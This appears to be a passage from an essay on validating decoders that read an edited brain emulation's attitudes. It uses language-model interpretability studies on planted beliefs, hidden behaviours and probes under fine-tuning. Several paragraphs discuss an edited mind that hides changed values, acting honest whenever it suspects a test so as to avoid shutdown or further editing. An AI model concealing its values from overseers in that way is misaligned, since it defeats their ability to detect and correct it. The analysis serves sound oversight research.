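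The probe also followed some changes of preference. When the researchers added a prompt such as "you adore cheese", the change in the probe's readings for tasks about cheese correlated strongly with the change in the model's choices (about 0.95). When a prompt told Gemma to play a cruel character, its new utilities had a correlation of −0.15 with its usual ones. A probe that still measured the usual preferences would therefore have had a correlation of about −0.15 with the new utilities. The actual probe's correlation was +0.24, so it followed the change, but only weakly.

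After an edit, the keepers can check whether the decoder's new readings predict the edited emulation's choices better than the readings stored before the edit. If they don't, the decoder may only be reproducing the original person's attitudes. The two sets of readings will be nearly identical after a small edit, so only the tasks where they differ are informative.

Changing the weights did much more damage to the probe's readings. Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen on 1,485 examples to make it sadistic, after which it picked the harmful task in 78 percent of its choices. Its scores on two tests of general knowledge and arithmetic stayed within about a point of the original's. The frozen probe's readings correlated at −0.10 with the edited model's utilities, compared with 0.94 for the original model on the same tasks. A refit probe reached 0.71, so the preferences were still readable.

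This is the closest published experiment to the case of the edited emulation. The decoder read preferences, the edit changed them, and the researchers detected the decoder's failure because they had measured the model's choices. However, the experiment covered only one edit to one model, and the researchers measured the new preferences with a prompt that also described the sadistic character, so the prompt may account for part of the failure. In another test, they used versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that other researchers had fine-tuned to take on characters, such as a sarcastic or a loving one. At the best of five layers, the frozen probe predicted each character's choices better than the original model's preferences did.

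The refit probe picked out the preferred task in only 66 percent of pairs, despite a correlation of 0.71. Refitting therefore shows how much agreement the keepers can reasonably expect from a frozen decoder after the edit. If the refit decoder also reaches only 66 percent, the frozen decoder's fall from 85 percent may come more from noisier choices than from a misplaced readout.

An agreement test also needs choices that are stable and have real consequences. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 language models perform the tasks they chose. The models chose shorter tasks when the work was tedious than when it was creative, and more capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences. Likewise, an emulation that had to sell the car would give better evidence than one that only said what it would do.

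### Interpreting the result

The rate of agreement between the decoder's readings and the network's behaviour does not, on its own, show which of them has changed, so each should also be compared with its own earlier values.

| | Behaviour unchanged | Behaviour changed |
|---|---|---|
| **Reading unchanged** | The attitude and the decoder are probably intact, unless the tasks miss the change | The decoder missed a real change, or the attitude no longer controls behaviour |
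| **Reading changed** | The decoder has probably failed, unless the emulation is hiding a change or acting from habit | If both changed in the same direction, the attitude has probably changed; if not, the decoder may also have failed |

Edits A, B and C all belong in the bottom left cell. For these edits, if a refit decoder predicts the emulation's behaviour as well as the old decoder did before the edit, that would suggest that only the readout has moved.

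The top right cell is harder to interpret. An edit that removes a phobia might make the emulation bolder in general, so that it lies more often because it is less afraid of being caught. Its aversion to deceit could be the same as before, in which case the decoder would be right to report no change. Tasks in which nobody could discover the lie would help to distinguish this from a weaker aversion to deceit that the decoder missed.

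Fine-tuning can also suppress a behaviour long before it removes the representation behind it. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small models on sequences from an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only some of its rules. The models soon almost stopped using the omitted rules in their output, but they could still interpret those rules in their input, and the related internal activity barely changed until fine-tuning had run for orders of magnitude longer.

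The same thing happened with real languages. Luo and colleagues took a model trained on English and French and fine-tuned it on English text alone. The model stopped writing French long before 100 training steps, but its internal ability to distinguish meaningful French from shuffled French declined only after about 100. Until then, a little more training on French immediately restored its ability to write the language.

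If the decoder's reading stays the same but behaviour changes, the old attitude could therefore be suppressed but recoverable. Alternatively, the decoder may never have read the attitude, only a related capacity such as recognition. An emulation could still recognise a deception after it had stopped minding deception, just as a model can understand French without being inclined to write it. Discriminant tests from before the edit, such as the surprise party, are the best way to tell these cases apart.

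### When agreement is misleading

A single edit can change both the decoder's reading and the model's behaviour without producing the attitude they seem to show. Gilg and colleagues found that adding activity along their probe's direction changed Gemma's choices but also raised its compliance with harmful requests from 0 to 65 percent. The direction evidently affected more than the model's task preferences.

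Suppose an edit made an emulation eager to please and also raised its decoder's scores. If the testers seemed to want honesty, the emulation would behave honestly and the decoder would report aversion to deceit. But the emulation might lie readily for someone who wanted a lie. The keepers could test for this by having some of the people in the tasks ask for deception. They could also check whether the edit changed the emulation's responses to requests unrelated to honesty.

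Strategic behaviour is harder to deal with. An emulation that no longer minded deceiving people might still want to avoid being shut down or edited again, and so behave honestly whenever it suspected a test. If the frozen decoder still worked, it would report indifference to deception, and the keepers might dismiss this correct reading as a decoder failure because the behaviour had not changed. A failed decoder that still reported aversion would match the behaviour perfectly. Tasks that look like ordinary life are less likely to make the emulation suspect a test, but they cannot rule out a change that it hides consistently.

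Even a cooperative emulation can pass because the tasks are too narrow. If it behaves honestly in all 120 tasks, the keepers can be 95 percent confident that it would deceive someone in fewer than about 2.5 percent of similar situations. This result is weak evidence about its behaviour in different situations, such as a chance to seize control of the project with nobody watching. The keepers may also be unable to stage such a situation convincingly.

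### Testing saved copies

Testing people repeatedly can change them. In *Action and Valence Modulate Choice and Choice-Induced Preference Change*, Koster, Duzel and Dolan (2015) found that after participants chose between unfamiliar photographs, they rated the ones they had chosen higher and the ones they had rejected lower. Someone who refuses to deceive in the first ten tasks may become more committed to honesty, or may work out what the experiment is about.

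Emulations would avoid this problem because their keepers could restart them from a saved state. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) considers groups of copied emulations that could preserve their shared values by returning to earlier saved versions. *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) describes "spurs", short-lived copies that do a single task and then end. The keepers could test each such copy in one situation, with no memory of the others. They could then change one detail, such as whether the buyer would ever find out about the fault, and see whether the choice changed.

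Restarting copies also lets us measure how much a choice varies. Unlike a person, twenty copies can each face the same car sale for the first time, after slightly different mornings. If the original mentions the car's fault in 19 of 20 runs and the edited version in 12, the edit has probably weakened its honesty in that situation, although a single run of each could easily have shown no difference.

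A large number of copies can give a false impression of certainty, however. If n copies face the same situation and their outcomes have a correlation of ρ, they provide as much information about the emulation's general honesty as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent trials in different situations. With 100 copies and a correlation of 0.5, this is about two. If the simulation is deterministic and the copies start out identical, ρ is 1 and the other 99 add nothing. The keepers would learn far more by using the 100 copies in 100 different situations.

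Even then, the copies would not provide independent evidence about the emulation's values. They all have the same edit, so a fault that makes one copy's behaviour misleading probably affects the others too. If one copy has a reason to hide its indifference to deceit, the rest have the same reason, and they can reach the same plan without communicating.

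## Testing the decoder on planted known answers

An emulation that suspects it is being tested can act honest when it isn't. Its keepers can avoid some of this uncertainty by planting an attitude themselves, so that they know the right answer. They can train a copy of the edited emulation until it minds a practice it used to accept, then check whether the decoder reports that attitude. This test can expose failures that comparisons of activity miss, but only if the training works and the planted attitude resembles a natural one.

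### Four ways to fix the answer

| Test | What fixes the right answer | What the keepers have to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Stored stimuli | A known fact about the stimulus, such as that two mugs are identical | The edit has not changed the correct reading for that stimulus |
| Attitude planted in a copy | The training that the copy received | The attitude took hold, and the network represents it as it would a natural one |
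| Direct stimulation | The state that the stimulation produces | The stimulated pattern means the same thing after the edit |
| Sham plant | The absence of any planted attitude | The procedure did not change the attitude by accident |

Stored stimuli take the least work because nobody has to alter a copy, but easy ones can give false reassurance. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, planted four traits in language models, including a strong concern for animal welfare. They had trained probes on the unmodified models to tell true statements from false ones, using simple material such as translations and facts about cities. They then applied these frozen probes to the altered models. In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with the animal-welfare trait, the AUC on simple statements fell only from 1.00 to 0.98. On statements about whether people,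 companies and objects were real or fictional, it fell from 0.84 to 0.62, so a test that stored only the simple statements would have passed the decoder despite this larger drop.

The lower figure could mean that the probe got worse at reading the model's beliefs or that the beliefs themselves became less accurate, because the labels describe the world rather than what the model believes. Planting did make the Qwen model less accurate about what exists. Averaged over the four traits, its answers gave the Tyrell Corporation, a company in the film *Blade Runner*, a 53 percent chance of being real, up from 3 percent. Some of the probe's apparent errors could therefore have been correct readings of mistaken beliefs. But the model's answers mostly gave more credence to things that do not exist, whereas the probe's average reading for real things dropped from 76 to 60 percent, so at least part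 of the decline was probably due to the probe.

The stored set should also cover each category of case separately, because Shire and Kim found that labelled items for each category caught failures that pooled checks had missed.

### How planting exposes a reversed decoder

To plant an attitude, the keepers start from several copies of the edited emulation. They train some to be averse to a practice and others to be indifferent to it, confirm from the copies' behaviour that the training worked, and then run the frozen decoder. In the two-activation example, the decoder would read these shares of states as "averse":

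| | Copies with planted aversion | Copies with planted indifference |
|---|---|---|
| Before any edit | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Edit A (shift by +1) | over 99.9% | 50% |
| Edit B (quarter-turn) | 50% | 50% |
| Edit C (half-turn) | 2.3% | 97.7% |
| Real reversal of attitudes, decoder intact | 97.7% | 2.3% |

Edit C did not change the distribution of activity or the CKA score, but ten copies with planted aversion would be enough to detect it, because the decoder would usually label all ten as indifferent. The test also distinguishes edit C from a real reversal of the emulation's attitudes, after which the decoder still works and correctly identifies the newly planted aversion. Edit A is detectable only in copies with planted indifference, so the keepers need both kinds of copies.

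The keepers have to make the plants after the edit and let the edited network develop its own representation of the new attitude. After edit C, the network's averse states lie around (−1, 0), so training that really makes a copy averse should produce states there. If the keepers instead wrote in averse activity stored before the edit, around (+1, 0), the decoder would report aversion regardless of how the edit had changed the network.

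### What decoders have read in models with planted beliefs

Gilg and colleagues made a sadistic version of Qwen, in effect planting an attitude, and their frozen preference probe failed on it. Most other experiments of this kind have planted false beliefs and used truth decoders.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, planted 24 false facts, one at a time, in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. The facts ranged from the plausible, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson turning down a move to the LIV tour, to the absurd, such as a law of gravity in which the force falls with the cube of distance. Their most successful method was synthetic document fine-tuning. For each fact, another model wrote 40,000 articles, textbook passages and other documents as if the fact were true, and the researchers trained Llama on these and an equal amount of ordinary web text.

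They then fitted probes to the edited model's activity on 200 true and false answers to general-knowledge questions. Because these probes were fitted after the edit, the experiment does not show how a frozen decoder, fitted before it, would have performed. For each false fact they had trained the model to believe, they tested the probes on one statement that agreed with the planted fact and one that agreed with reality. A decoder of belief should classify the first as true and the second as false, and the probes usually did for all but the most absurd planted facts.

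However, the probes gave much the same result when the researchers had only asserted the false fact in a prompt. When challenged, the prompted models often abandoned the claim, while the fine-tuned models usually defended it. The probes may therefore have detected something weaker than belief, namely what a model was going along with at that moment. A decoder of aversion to deceit could likewise respond to an emulation that was only playing an honest character.

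A frozen decoder passed a similar test in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026). The decoder was a Jacobian lens, which translates activity from a network's middle layers into words. Sutradhar and Roger fitted it to an original Qwen model with 8 billion parameters, then applied it to versions with planted false facts and counted how often words such as "false" and "mistaken" appeared. The count was low for a fact planted in the model and much higher for false facts that were not. The higher count helps rule out a broken decoder, because one that never produced such words would also have scored low on the planted facts. The comparison was not perfectly matched, since a different model had generated the text for the unplanted facts.

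In the same experiments, Sutradhar and Roger also rewarded a model for acting on a false fact without mentioning that it came from the prompt. This reward was nearly the same as their main behavioural measure of belief, and they caution that training on a measure makes its results harder to trust. The keepers should therefore confirm a plant with tasks not used to create it, and never adjust a plant to make the decoder read it correctly.

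### Direct stimulation

Instead of training a copy, the keepers could switch on the activity that represents aversion and check whether the decoder detects it. Researchers do something similar to language models in concept-injection experiments. They find the pattern of activity that goes with a concept, such as bread, add it while the model is processing something unrelated, and ask the model whether it notices an injected thought. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments with 50 such patterns.

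Introspection experiments test a model's reports about itself, not an external decoder, but their controls are useful for decoders too. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) counts a model as detecting injections only if it reports them more often when one is present than when none is. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), when the prompt included a document explaining how such detection might work, a model identified injections in 39.9 percent of cases, with false positives in 0.8 percent. Without any document, injection had almost no effect on its answers, so a model may fail to report a planted state because of how it was prompted.

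A stimulation test can easily become circular when the decoder is linear. If the keepers add a pattern along the decoder's direction, the score has to rise, however the rest of the network now uses that activity. The decoder would pass after edit B and even after edit C.

To avoid this, the keepers should choose the pattern by its effect on behaviour. They could stimulate different groups of neurons in the edited emulation until they found a pattern that made it balk at deceiving a buyer, and only then look at the decoder. After edit C, that pattern would push the state towards (−1, 0), and the decoder would wrongly report indifference. They could also stimulate an earlier stage of processing, so that the edited network itself produces the activity that the decoder reads downstream. Either method may have unintended effects, as when Gilg and colleagues' preference direction also made Gemma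 comply with harmful requests.

The strength of the stimulation also needs calibrating. A stimulus that is too weak would make a good decoder appear to fail, and one that is too strong could push the network into a state it never reaches naturally. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) reports that the raw patterns for concepts grew about twentyfold in size between layers 21 and 41 of a Gemma model. Its experiments therefore used relative strengths, but equal relative strengths do not guarantee equal effects on behaviour.

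### Sham plants

In a sham plant, the tester carries out the whole procedure without planting the attitude. For stimulation, the tester announces a possible injection but makes none. *Did I See It or Think It?* adds a second control, in which the researchers score the model's answer against an unrelated concept to see how often it would match by chance.

When a plant is made by training, the sham should receive the same amount of training on neutral material. In one experiment, Nutter and colleagues trained a control model on ordinary text of the same length as each synthetic document. Slocum and colleagues, also in one experiment, planted true facts alongside false ones so that a probe could not succeed just by recognising the style of synthetic documents.

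The keepers could train some copies on gardening articles and compare them with untouched copies. Suppose the decoder outputs "averse" for 10 percent of proposals in the untouched copies, 30 percent in the gardening copies and 80 percent in the copies with planted aversion. Training alone then accounts for about 20 points of the 70-point rise. Without the gardening copies, the keepers would have counted all 70 points as detection of the planted aversion.

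### Planted traits may be easier to read

A decoder could do well on planted attitudes because training leaves a conspicuous mark that natural attitudes lack. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found such marks in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They compared 33 narrowly trained language models with the originals, using the first few words of random web pages unrelated to the training. When they added the average difference in activity back into the trained model, its writing became more like the training material. For example, a model trained to prefer cats filled a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist with references to cats.

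An AI investigator that could see the activity differences identified the general aim of the training for 91 percent of the models, compared with 39 percent for the strongest investigator that could only chat with them. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no such trace. The researchers suspect that the traces come from overfitting, because every training document was about the same subject and the model could improve its predictions by keeping that subject active all the time.

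Mixing in unrelated text made the traces much weaker, even at one unrelated document for every ten about the planted fact, although one model then learned the fact less well. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) later found mixing less dependable. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, they used seven training methods to plant three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and adjusted the training so that each quirk appeared about equally often in behaviour. Mixing in an equal amount of unrelated material made the quirks harder for one reading method to find in two of eight comparisons, easier in two, and neither harder nor easier in the other four.

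The planting method greatly affected the results, even though the models' behaviour was matched. Szablewski and colleagues read the models with activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activity. The oracles identified the quirk 41 percent of the time in models trained directly, but only 16 percent of the time in models that had learned it from the output of another planted model, possibly because the second group never saw the stylistically odd documents that had left traces in the first.

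In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) found a similar dependence across 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, including flattery and secret geopolitical loyalties. They checked that each model showed its behaviour more strongly than the original model did, then measured how often an AI investigator could identify the behaviour. Among models with one form of training against confession, tools that read internal activity raised the success rate from 40 to 47 percent when the behaviour had been trained in using documents describing it, but made almost no difference when it had been trained in using example conversations.

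The investigators had to discover an unknown trait, which is harder than answering one fixed question about deceit. The percentages therefore do not predict a frozen decoder's accuracy, but they show that plants with the same behaviour can differ greatly in how readable they are. The keepers should use several planting methods and give most weight to the worst result.

Testers should also avoid training a new decoder on the planted copies. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained Qwen models to keep a secret word, such as "leaf", and then trained oracles on those models' activity. In the setting with the clearest effect, an oracle trained on a model with the same secret word recovered it 35 percent of the time, compared with 94 percent for an oracle trained on the original model. The word was still detectable inside the first oracle, which had apparently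 learned not to report it.

Linear probes in the same study identified the secret word almost perfectly, even when the models were discussing something else. But the researchers point out that examples from the same model appeared in both the training and the test data, so the probes could have been recognising the model rather than the word. Any decoder fitted to copies of a network with planted answers therefore needs to be tested on copies that were not used to fit it.

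### Error seeding

Software engineers met the same problem when they wanted to know how many errors their testing had missed. In the early 1970s Harlan Mills, a computer scientist at IBM, proposed adding known errors to a program and seeing how many the testers found. If they find s of the S seeded errors and n of the program's own, the estimated total number of its own errors is

N = n × S / s

Suppose the keepers fear that the edit removed the emulation's aversion to some kinds of dishonesty. They plant 50 such losses in copies, and the decoder detects 45. It then reports 18 losses in the edited emulation itself. If all 18 are real, the estimated total is 18 × 50/45, or 20, so the decoder has probably missed two.

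The formula assumes that seeded errors are as easy to find as real ones. If the decoder detects natural losses only half as often as planted ones, it finds 45 percent of the natural losses. The true total is then 18/0.45, or 40, and the decoder has missed 22. Narrow training leaves traces that make it plausible that plants are easier to find than natural losses, although a plant that the network represents in an unusual way could be harder to read than a natural attitude.

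### The arithmetic of a clean result

If the decoder reads every plant correctly, Mills's formula estimates that it has missed nothing, which is too optimistic for a small test. A decoder with a miss rate of p reads n independent plants without a miss with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a decoder misses 5 percent of planted answers, the probability that it reads all 59 correctly is 0.95⁵⁹, or 0.0485, and a higher miss rate makes this even less likely. A result of 59 correct readings out of 59 therefore shows with 95 percent confidence that the miss rate is below 5 percent. With 58 planted answers the probability is 0.051, just above the 0.05 limit. If the decoder misses one, the same conclusion requires 93 planted answers in total. Showing that the miss rate is below 1 percent requires 299 without a miss.

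The bound holds only if the plants are independent and representative. Fifty-nine readings from a single planted copy are not independent, because anything unusual about that copy affects all of them. If the correlation between readings is 0.1, they are equivalent to about nine independent readings by the formula for repeated copies, and the bound rises from 5 percent to roughly 29 percent. If the plants are unrepresentative, the bound doesn't apply to natural attitudes. A decoder that missed 0.5 percent of plants but 30 percent of natural cases would miss none of 59 independent plants about three times in four.

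The bound also applies only to misses. To bound the rate of false reports of aversion, such as those that edit A causes, the keepers need another 59 copies with planted indifference. If the 59 planted aversions cover six kinds of deceit, with about ten for each kind, a test with no misses bounds the miss rate for any one kind at only about 26 percent.

### When the plant is at fault

Attempts to plant a known answer sometimes fail. One of Slocum and colleagues' models used the false law of gravity to solve physics problems but could still identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Nutter and colleagues tried to plant general misbehaviour using bad medical advice. With one method, the model misbehaved in only 0.13 percent of its answers when the change was applied at normal strength, compared with 15 percent for standard training. It reached a rate similar to that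 of standard training only when they tripled the strength of the change.

If planting fails in 10 of 59 cases, a perfect decoder will seem to miss 17 percent of the planted answers. Testers therefore have to discard the failed cases, and they should identify them from the network's behaviour before looking at the decoder's readings. If they instead discarded the cases the decoder could not read, every decoder would pass.

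A planted aversion can also change the network's behavior as intended but be encoded differently from a natural one. Suppose the network in the two-activation example has a third activation, and training makes a copy of the network avoid deceit by raising only that activation. The frozen decoder reads the first activation, so it outputs indifference. It fails the test, although it may decode natural aversion perfectly.

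Slocum and colleagues looked for separate codes with a stricter, adversarial kind of probe. They planted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller Llama model and included 20 more facts that they had not planted. They trained probes to separate true from false on 59 of the 60 facts and tested them on the one left out. The probes correctly labelled most of the planted falsehoods as false, so the model represented those falsehoods differently from real knowledge. The probes found no direction that distinguished the most plausible falsehoods from real knowledge. These were all the false events dated after the model's original training data ended and three of the five dated before.

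A detectable difference does not prove that the model disbelieved the fact. The adversarial probe seemed to rely partly on how normal a statement was, and the synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do. Still, the pattern suggests that the keepers should plant attitudes the person could easily have held, such as a slightly stronger dislike of flattery, which would probably fit into the existing code better than a sudden delight in fraud.

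Planting can also disturb the rest of the network. Nutter and colleagues measured how decisively models preferred one item to another, on a scale where 100 means a completely consistent choice. Standard planting lowered Qwen's average from 65 to 33. In a version that the researchers had chat-trained themselves, it also cut the school mathematics score from 82 to 3 percent. A decoder that seems to misread such a copy might be correctly reading attitudes that the planting blurred.

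Their remedy, grafting, trains the planted trait into the base model and then adds the resulting weight changes to the finished chat model. This did less damage. Qwen's decisiveness fell to 45 and its mathematics score to 65 percent, though the planted traits were sometimes weaker. The keepers could try something similar by training a saved copy of the original emulation and adding the weight changes to the edited one. But those changes would use the original's code. After edit C, they would push the network towards (+1, 0), a state that the decoder reads as aversion but in which the edited network is indifferent. The decoder would appear to pass, and the plant's failure would show only in the edited network's behaviour.

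### The cost to the copies

Szablewski and colleagues trained 157 planted models for a single study. If an emulation of a person has experiences and interests, so do its copies, and a test with 59 planted aversions and 59 planted indifferences would alter 118 people. Half of them would become more willing to deceive others, and the keepers would presumably stop most of them after the test. The keepers would then be acting on an answer to a disputed question about personal identity, namely whether stopping a copy after an hour is more like a death or more like forgetting the hour.

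The original person could consent before the scan, but it is less clear that this consent would bind a copy, which has to live with the change and may not want its old values back. A copy trained to be indifferent to deceit might no longer care about the original's reasons for agreeing.

The keepers can reduce the burden by starting with stored stimuli, using brief stimulation that wears off, and planting attitudes only if those tests leave real doubt. They could also plant something trivial, such as a dislike of a colour, but success would be weak evidence that the decoder can read moral attitudes. Planting several attitudes in one copy would alter fewer people, but the readings would no longer be independent, and earlier plants may disturb later ones.

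## What can be established without ground truth about values

Each of the checks so far relied on something that the keepers took to have survived the edit, such as the emulation's indifference to identical mugs or the link between its attitudes and its actions. A five-step argument suggests that the keepers cannot do without some assumption of this kind:

1. The keepers trained the decoder on the original person, for whom they had independent evidence of the attitudes.
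2. An edit can change the attitudes, the way in which activity encodes them, or both.
3. Any set of readings after the edit could come from new attitudes in the old code or from old attitudes in a new code.
4. Behaviour can decide between these explanations only if the edited mind still acts on its attitudes, and the edit may have changed that too.
5. The keepers have no other way to learn the attitudes.

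If all five steps hold, no amount of evidence from readings and behaviour can prove that the decoder is accurate. The keepers can still have good evidence that it is, but that evidence is only as good as their assumption about what the edit left unchanged. Step 3 is close to a mathematical fact, but steps 1, 4 and 5 are open to dispute.

### Edit D and its concealed variant

Edit C, the half-turn, left the attitudes unchanged, but the decoder misread nearly all of them. Edit D reverses the attitudes without changing the code, so the decoder still reads them correctly.

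In the two-activation example, edits C and D differ only in whether the outgoing connections are reversed. Suppose that the two units receive input from the parts of the network that analyse a proposal and send output to the parts that determine the response. Both edits reverse every incoming connection, which moves the state for an objectionable proposal from around (+1, 0) to around (−1, 0). Edit C also reverses the outgoing connections, so the two changes cancel out for the rest of the network and the attitudes survive. Edit D leaves the outgoing connections as they were, so the rest of the network treats the objectionable proposal as acceptable.

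| | Outgoing connections unchanged | Outgoing connections reversed |
|---|---|---|
| **Incoming connections unchanged** | No edit: readings right | Attitudes reversed, readings unchanged and wrong |
| **Incoming connections reversed** | Edit D: attitudes reversed, readings reversed and right | Edit C: attitudes unchanged, readings reversed and wrong |

The two units respond to every proposal exactly the same way after edit C as after edit D, so no analysis of their activity can tell the edits apart.

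The keepers of an emulation have a record of its wiring, and in a network this small they could look at the outgoing connections. In a brain, those connections lead to other neurons whose own code the edit may have changed. To know that a group of downstream cells still represents refusal, the keepers would need a second decoder, which would be open to the same doubts. The problem recurs at each step until the activity reaches the voice or the hands, where the keepers are observing behaviour.

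Behaviour distinguishes the two edits if the mind acts on its new attitudes. But after edit D, the mind might know what its keepers hope to see and keep acting as the original person would. In this concealed variant, the readings have reversed and the behaviour has not, as after edit C, and the decoder agrees with behaviour 15 percent of the time in both cases. The keepers need to replace the decoder after edit C, but in the concealed variant it still works.

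Planting an attitude could distinguish edit C from the concealed edit D, because the decoder would misread a planted aversion after C but not after D. But the keepers have to confirm from behaviour that the planting worked, and a copy that was already pretending to mind deceit will act the same once it really does. They would do better to plant an aversion that the emulation has no motive to fake, such as a dislike of working at night. If the decoder reads that correctly, they can infer that the code for aversion has survived.

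The inference holds only if the mind encodes a dislike of night work and a dislike of deceit in the same way. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) discusses a similar condition, uniformity, as one of four proposed criteria for treating a language model's internal state as a belief. Uniformity requires the same decoding scheme to work in every subject area, and using one direction but flipping its sign for some subjects would count as a different scheme. A half-turn confined to proposals about deceit would be such a flip, and the planted dislike of night work would not reveal it. The evidence from language models is discouraging, since the paper cites experiments in which the direction that separated true from false statements seemed to differ even between positive and negative statements about cities. The keepers therefore face a trade-off. A planted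 attitude closer to deceit is more likely to be encoded in the same way, but the emulation has more reason to fake it.

### Why unlabelled readings are not enough

Garg and colleagues, who introduced average thresholded confidence, also proved a general result that supports step 3. Let x be a pattern of activity and y an attitude. The keepers know how often each pattern occurred with each attitude before the edit, p_s(x, y), but afterwards they can measure only how often each pattern occurs, p_t(x). The decoder's accuracy also depends on p_t(y | x), the probability of each attitude given the activity after the edit. Garg and colleagues showed that the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier can be worked out if and only if p_s(x, y), p_t(x) and the assumptions about the change allow only one p_t(y | x).

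Even unlimited unlabeled data cannot determine the old decoder's accuracy. Edits C and D have the same p_t(x) but opposite values of p_t(y | x), so the accuracy could be either 2.3 or 97.7 percent. Knowing p_t(y | x) would reveal which, but it would also be enough to build the best possible decoder for the edited network. So in general, checking the old decoder without labels is as hard as finding an ideal replacement.

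No single method of estimating accuracy therefore works for every kind of change. Two assumptions about the change are common in machine learning. Under covariate shift, some patterns of activity have become more common, but each pattern still indicates each attitude with the same probability as before. Under label shift, the mix of attitudes has changed, but each attitude still produces the same distribution of activity.

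Suppose that before the edit a decoder read "averse" for half the proposals and "indifferent" for the other half, and that 90 percent of the "averse" readings and 70 percent of the "indifferent" ones were correct. The mind was therefore averse to 60 percent of the proposals. The decoder detected 75 percent of these and wrongly read 12.5 percent of the rest as "averse". After the edit, only 30 percent of the readings are "averse".

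| Assumption | Estimated share of proposals the mind is averse to | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 48% | 76% |
| Label shift | 28% | 84% |

The same readings indicate a moderate or severe loss of aversion, depending on the assumption. Both assumptions also imply that the code has survived, which is what the keepers were trying to find out. Both assumptions are false after edit C.

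### What several readouts can show together

Another approach requires assumptions about the decoders but not about the edit. *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure* (Steinhardt and Liang, 2016) shows how to estimate error rates from three sources of evidence that are independent once the true answer is fixed. For three attitude decoders, this independence means a mistake by one does not make a mistake by another more likely.

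In the simplest case, each decoder errs equally often on both attitudes. Write each reading as +1 for "averse" and −1 for "indifferent", and let aᵢ be twice decoder i's accuracy minus 1. If cᵢⱼ is the average product of the readings from decoders i and j, then cᵢⱼ = aᵢaⱼ, and so

a₁² = c₁₂c₁₃ / c₂₃

The keepers can calculate the right-hand side without knowing any of the attitudes. If the three decoders are 90, 80 and 70 percent accurate, the average products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, and a₁² is 0.64. But a₁ could be +0.8 or −0.8, so the first decoder is either 90 or 10 percent accurate. Steinhardt and Liang acknowledge this limit, using a handwritten-digit classifier as an example. If the meanings of 0 and 1 swap after training and nothing else changes, unlabelled data cannot reveal the swap. Their method reports the lowest error rate among the possible relabellings, which they call the optimistic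 risk. An exact estimate is impossible with only two sources.

Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, met the same ambiguity. Without further information, reversing all the true answers and replacing every error rate with one minus itself fits the data equally well. They resolve it by assuming that most of the classifiers do better than chance. This works if an edit reverses one decoder but fails if it reverses all of them:

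| | Before the edit | First decoder reversed | All three reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracies | 90%, 80%, 70% | 10%, 80%, 70% | 10%, 20%, 30% |
| Estimated accuracies | 90%, 80%, 70% | 10%, 80%, 70% | 90%, 80%, 70% |
| How often the first two disagree | 26% | 74% | 26% |

Partial damage can be as hard to detect as a complete reversal. Suppose the edit reverses all three decoders on one proposal in five, perhaps the ones that involve friends. Their true accuracies drop to 74, 68 and 62 percent. Every decoder still beats chance, but the estimated accuracies do not change, because decoders that reverse together agree as often as before. The method measures how well each decoder tracks whatever the three have in common, which after the edit is no longer the attitude.

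The keepers might add behavioural tests to the panel, since an edit to the code should not affect them. But suppose edit C reverses three neural decoders and leaves two behavioural tests intact. Under the assumption that most judges beat chance, the calculation would then treat the three decoders as correct and the behavioural tests as reversed. The result depends on how many decoders the keepers happened to train. They would do better to choose readouts that a single edit is unlikely to affect together, such as decoders of distant brain regions, and to count several decoders of one region as a single judge.

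#### Using rules that a reversal would break

Platanios and colleagues found that logical constraints can sometimes resolve the ambiguity. Their main example is a system that sorts noun phrases into categories. Nothing can be both a city and an animal, and every cat is an animal, so answers that break either rule must include a mistake. On four real datasets, their accuracy estimates came within a few percent of the true values.

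A similar rule for attitudes is that someone who is averse to part of a proposal is averse to the whole. For example, a person who objects to lying to a buyer should also object to lying to the buyer and then washing the car. After edit C, the decoder would break this rule by reporting indifference to the lie, aversion to washing the car, and indifference to the two together. If the mind is averse to half of the single proposals, half of all random pairs contain exactly one proposal it is averse to, and nearly all of those pairs would break the rule.

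This also provides some evidence against edit D. If edit D produces the same activity as edit C for the pairs too, the edited mind really is averse to washing a car but has no objection to lying and then washing it. Such a mind is possible, but a simple change of values would be unlikely to produce it. A mind with coherent new attitudes would respond differently to the pairs. The reference set should therefore include combined proposals, which take little work to add. The rule has exceptions, since someone might mind a lie but not a lie followed by an immediate confession. The keepers should therefore find out how often the original person broke it.

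#### Alarms that need no knowledge of the answers

*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) makes even weaker assumptions. If two decoders disagree about 30 of 100 proposals, at least one is wrong about each of those 30, so they make at least 30 errors between them and cannot both be more than 85 percent accurate. If the keepers require both to be 90 percent accurate, they know that at least one has failed, whatever the true attitudes are. This kind of alarm never gives a false positive, but it does not identify which decoder is faulty.

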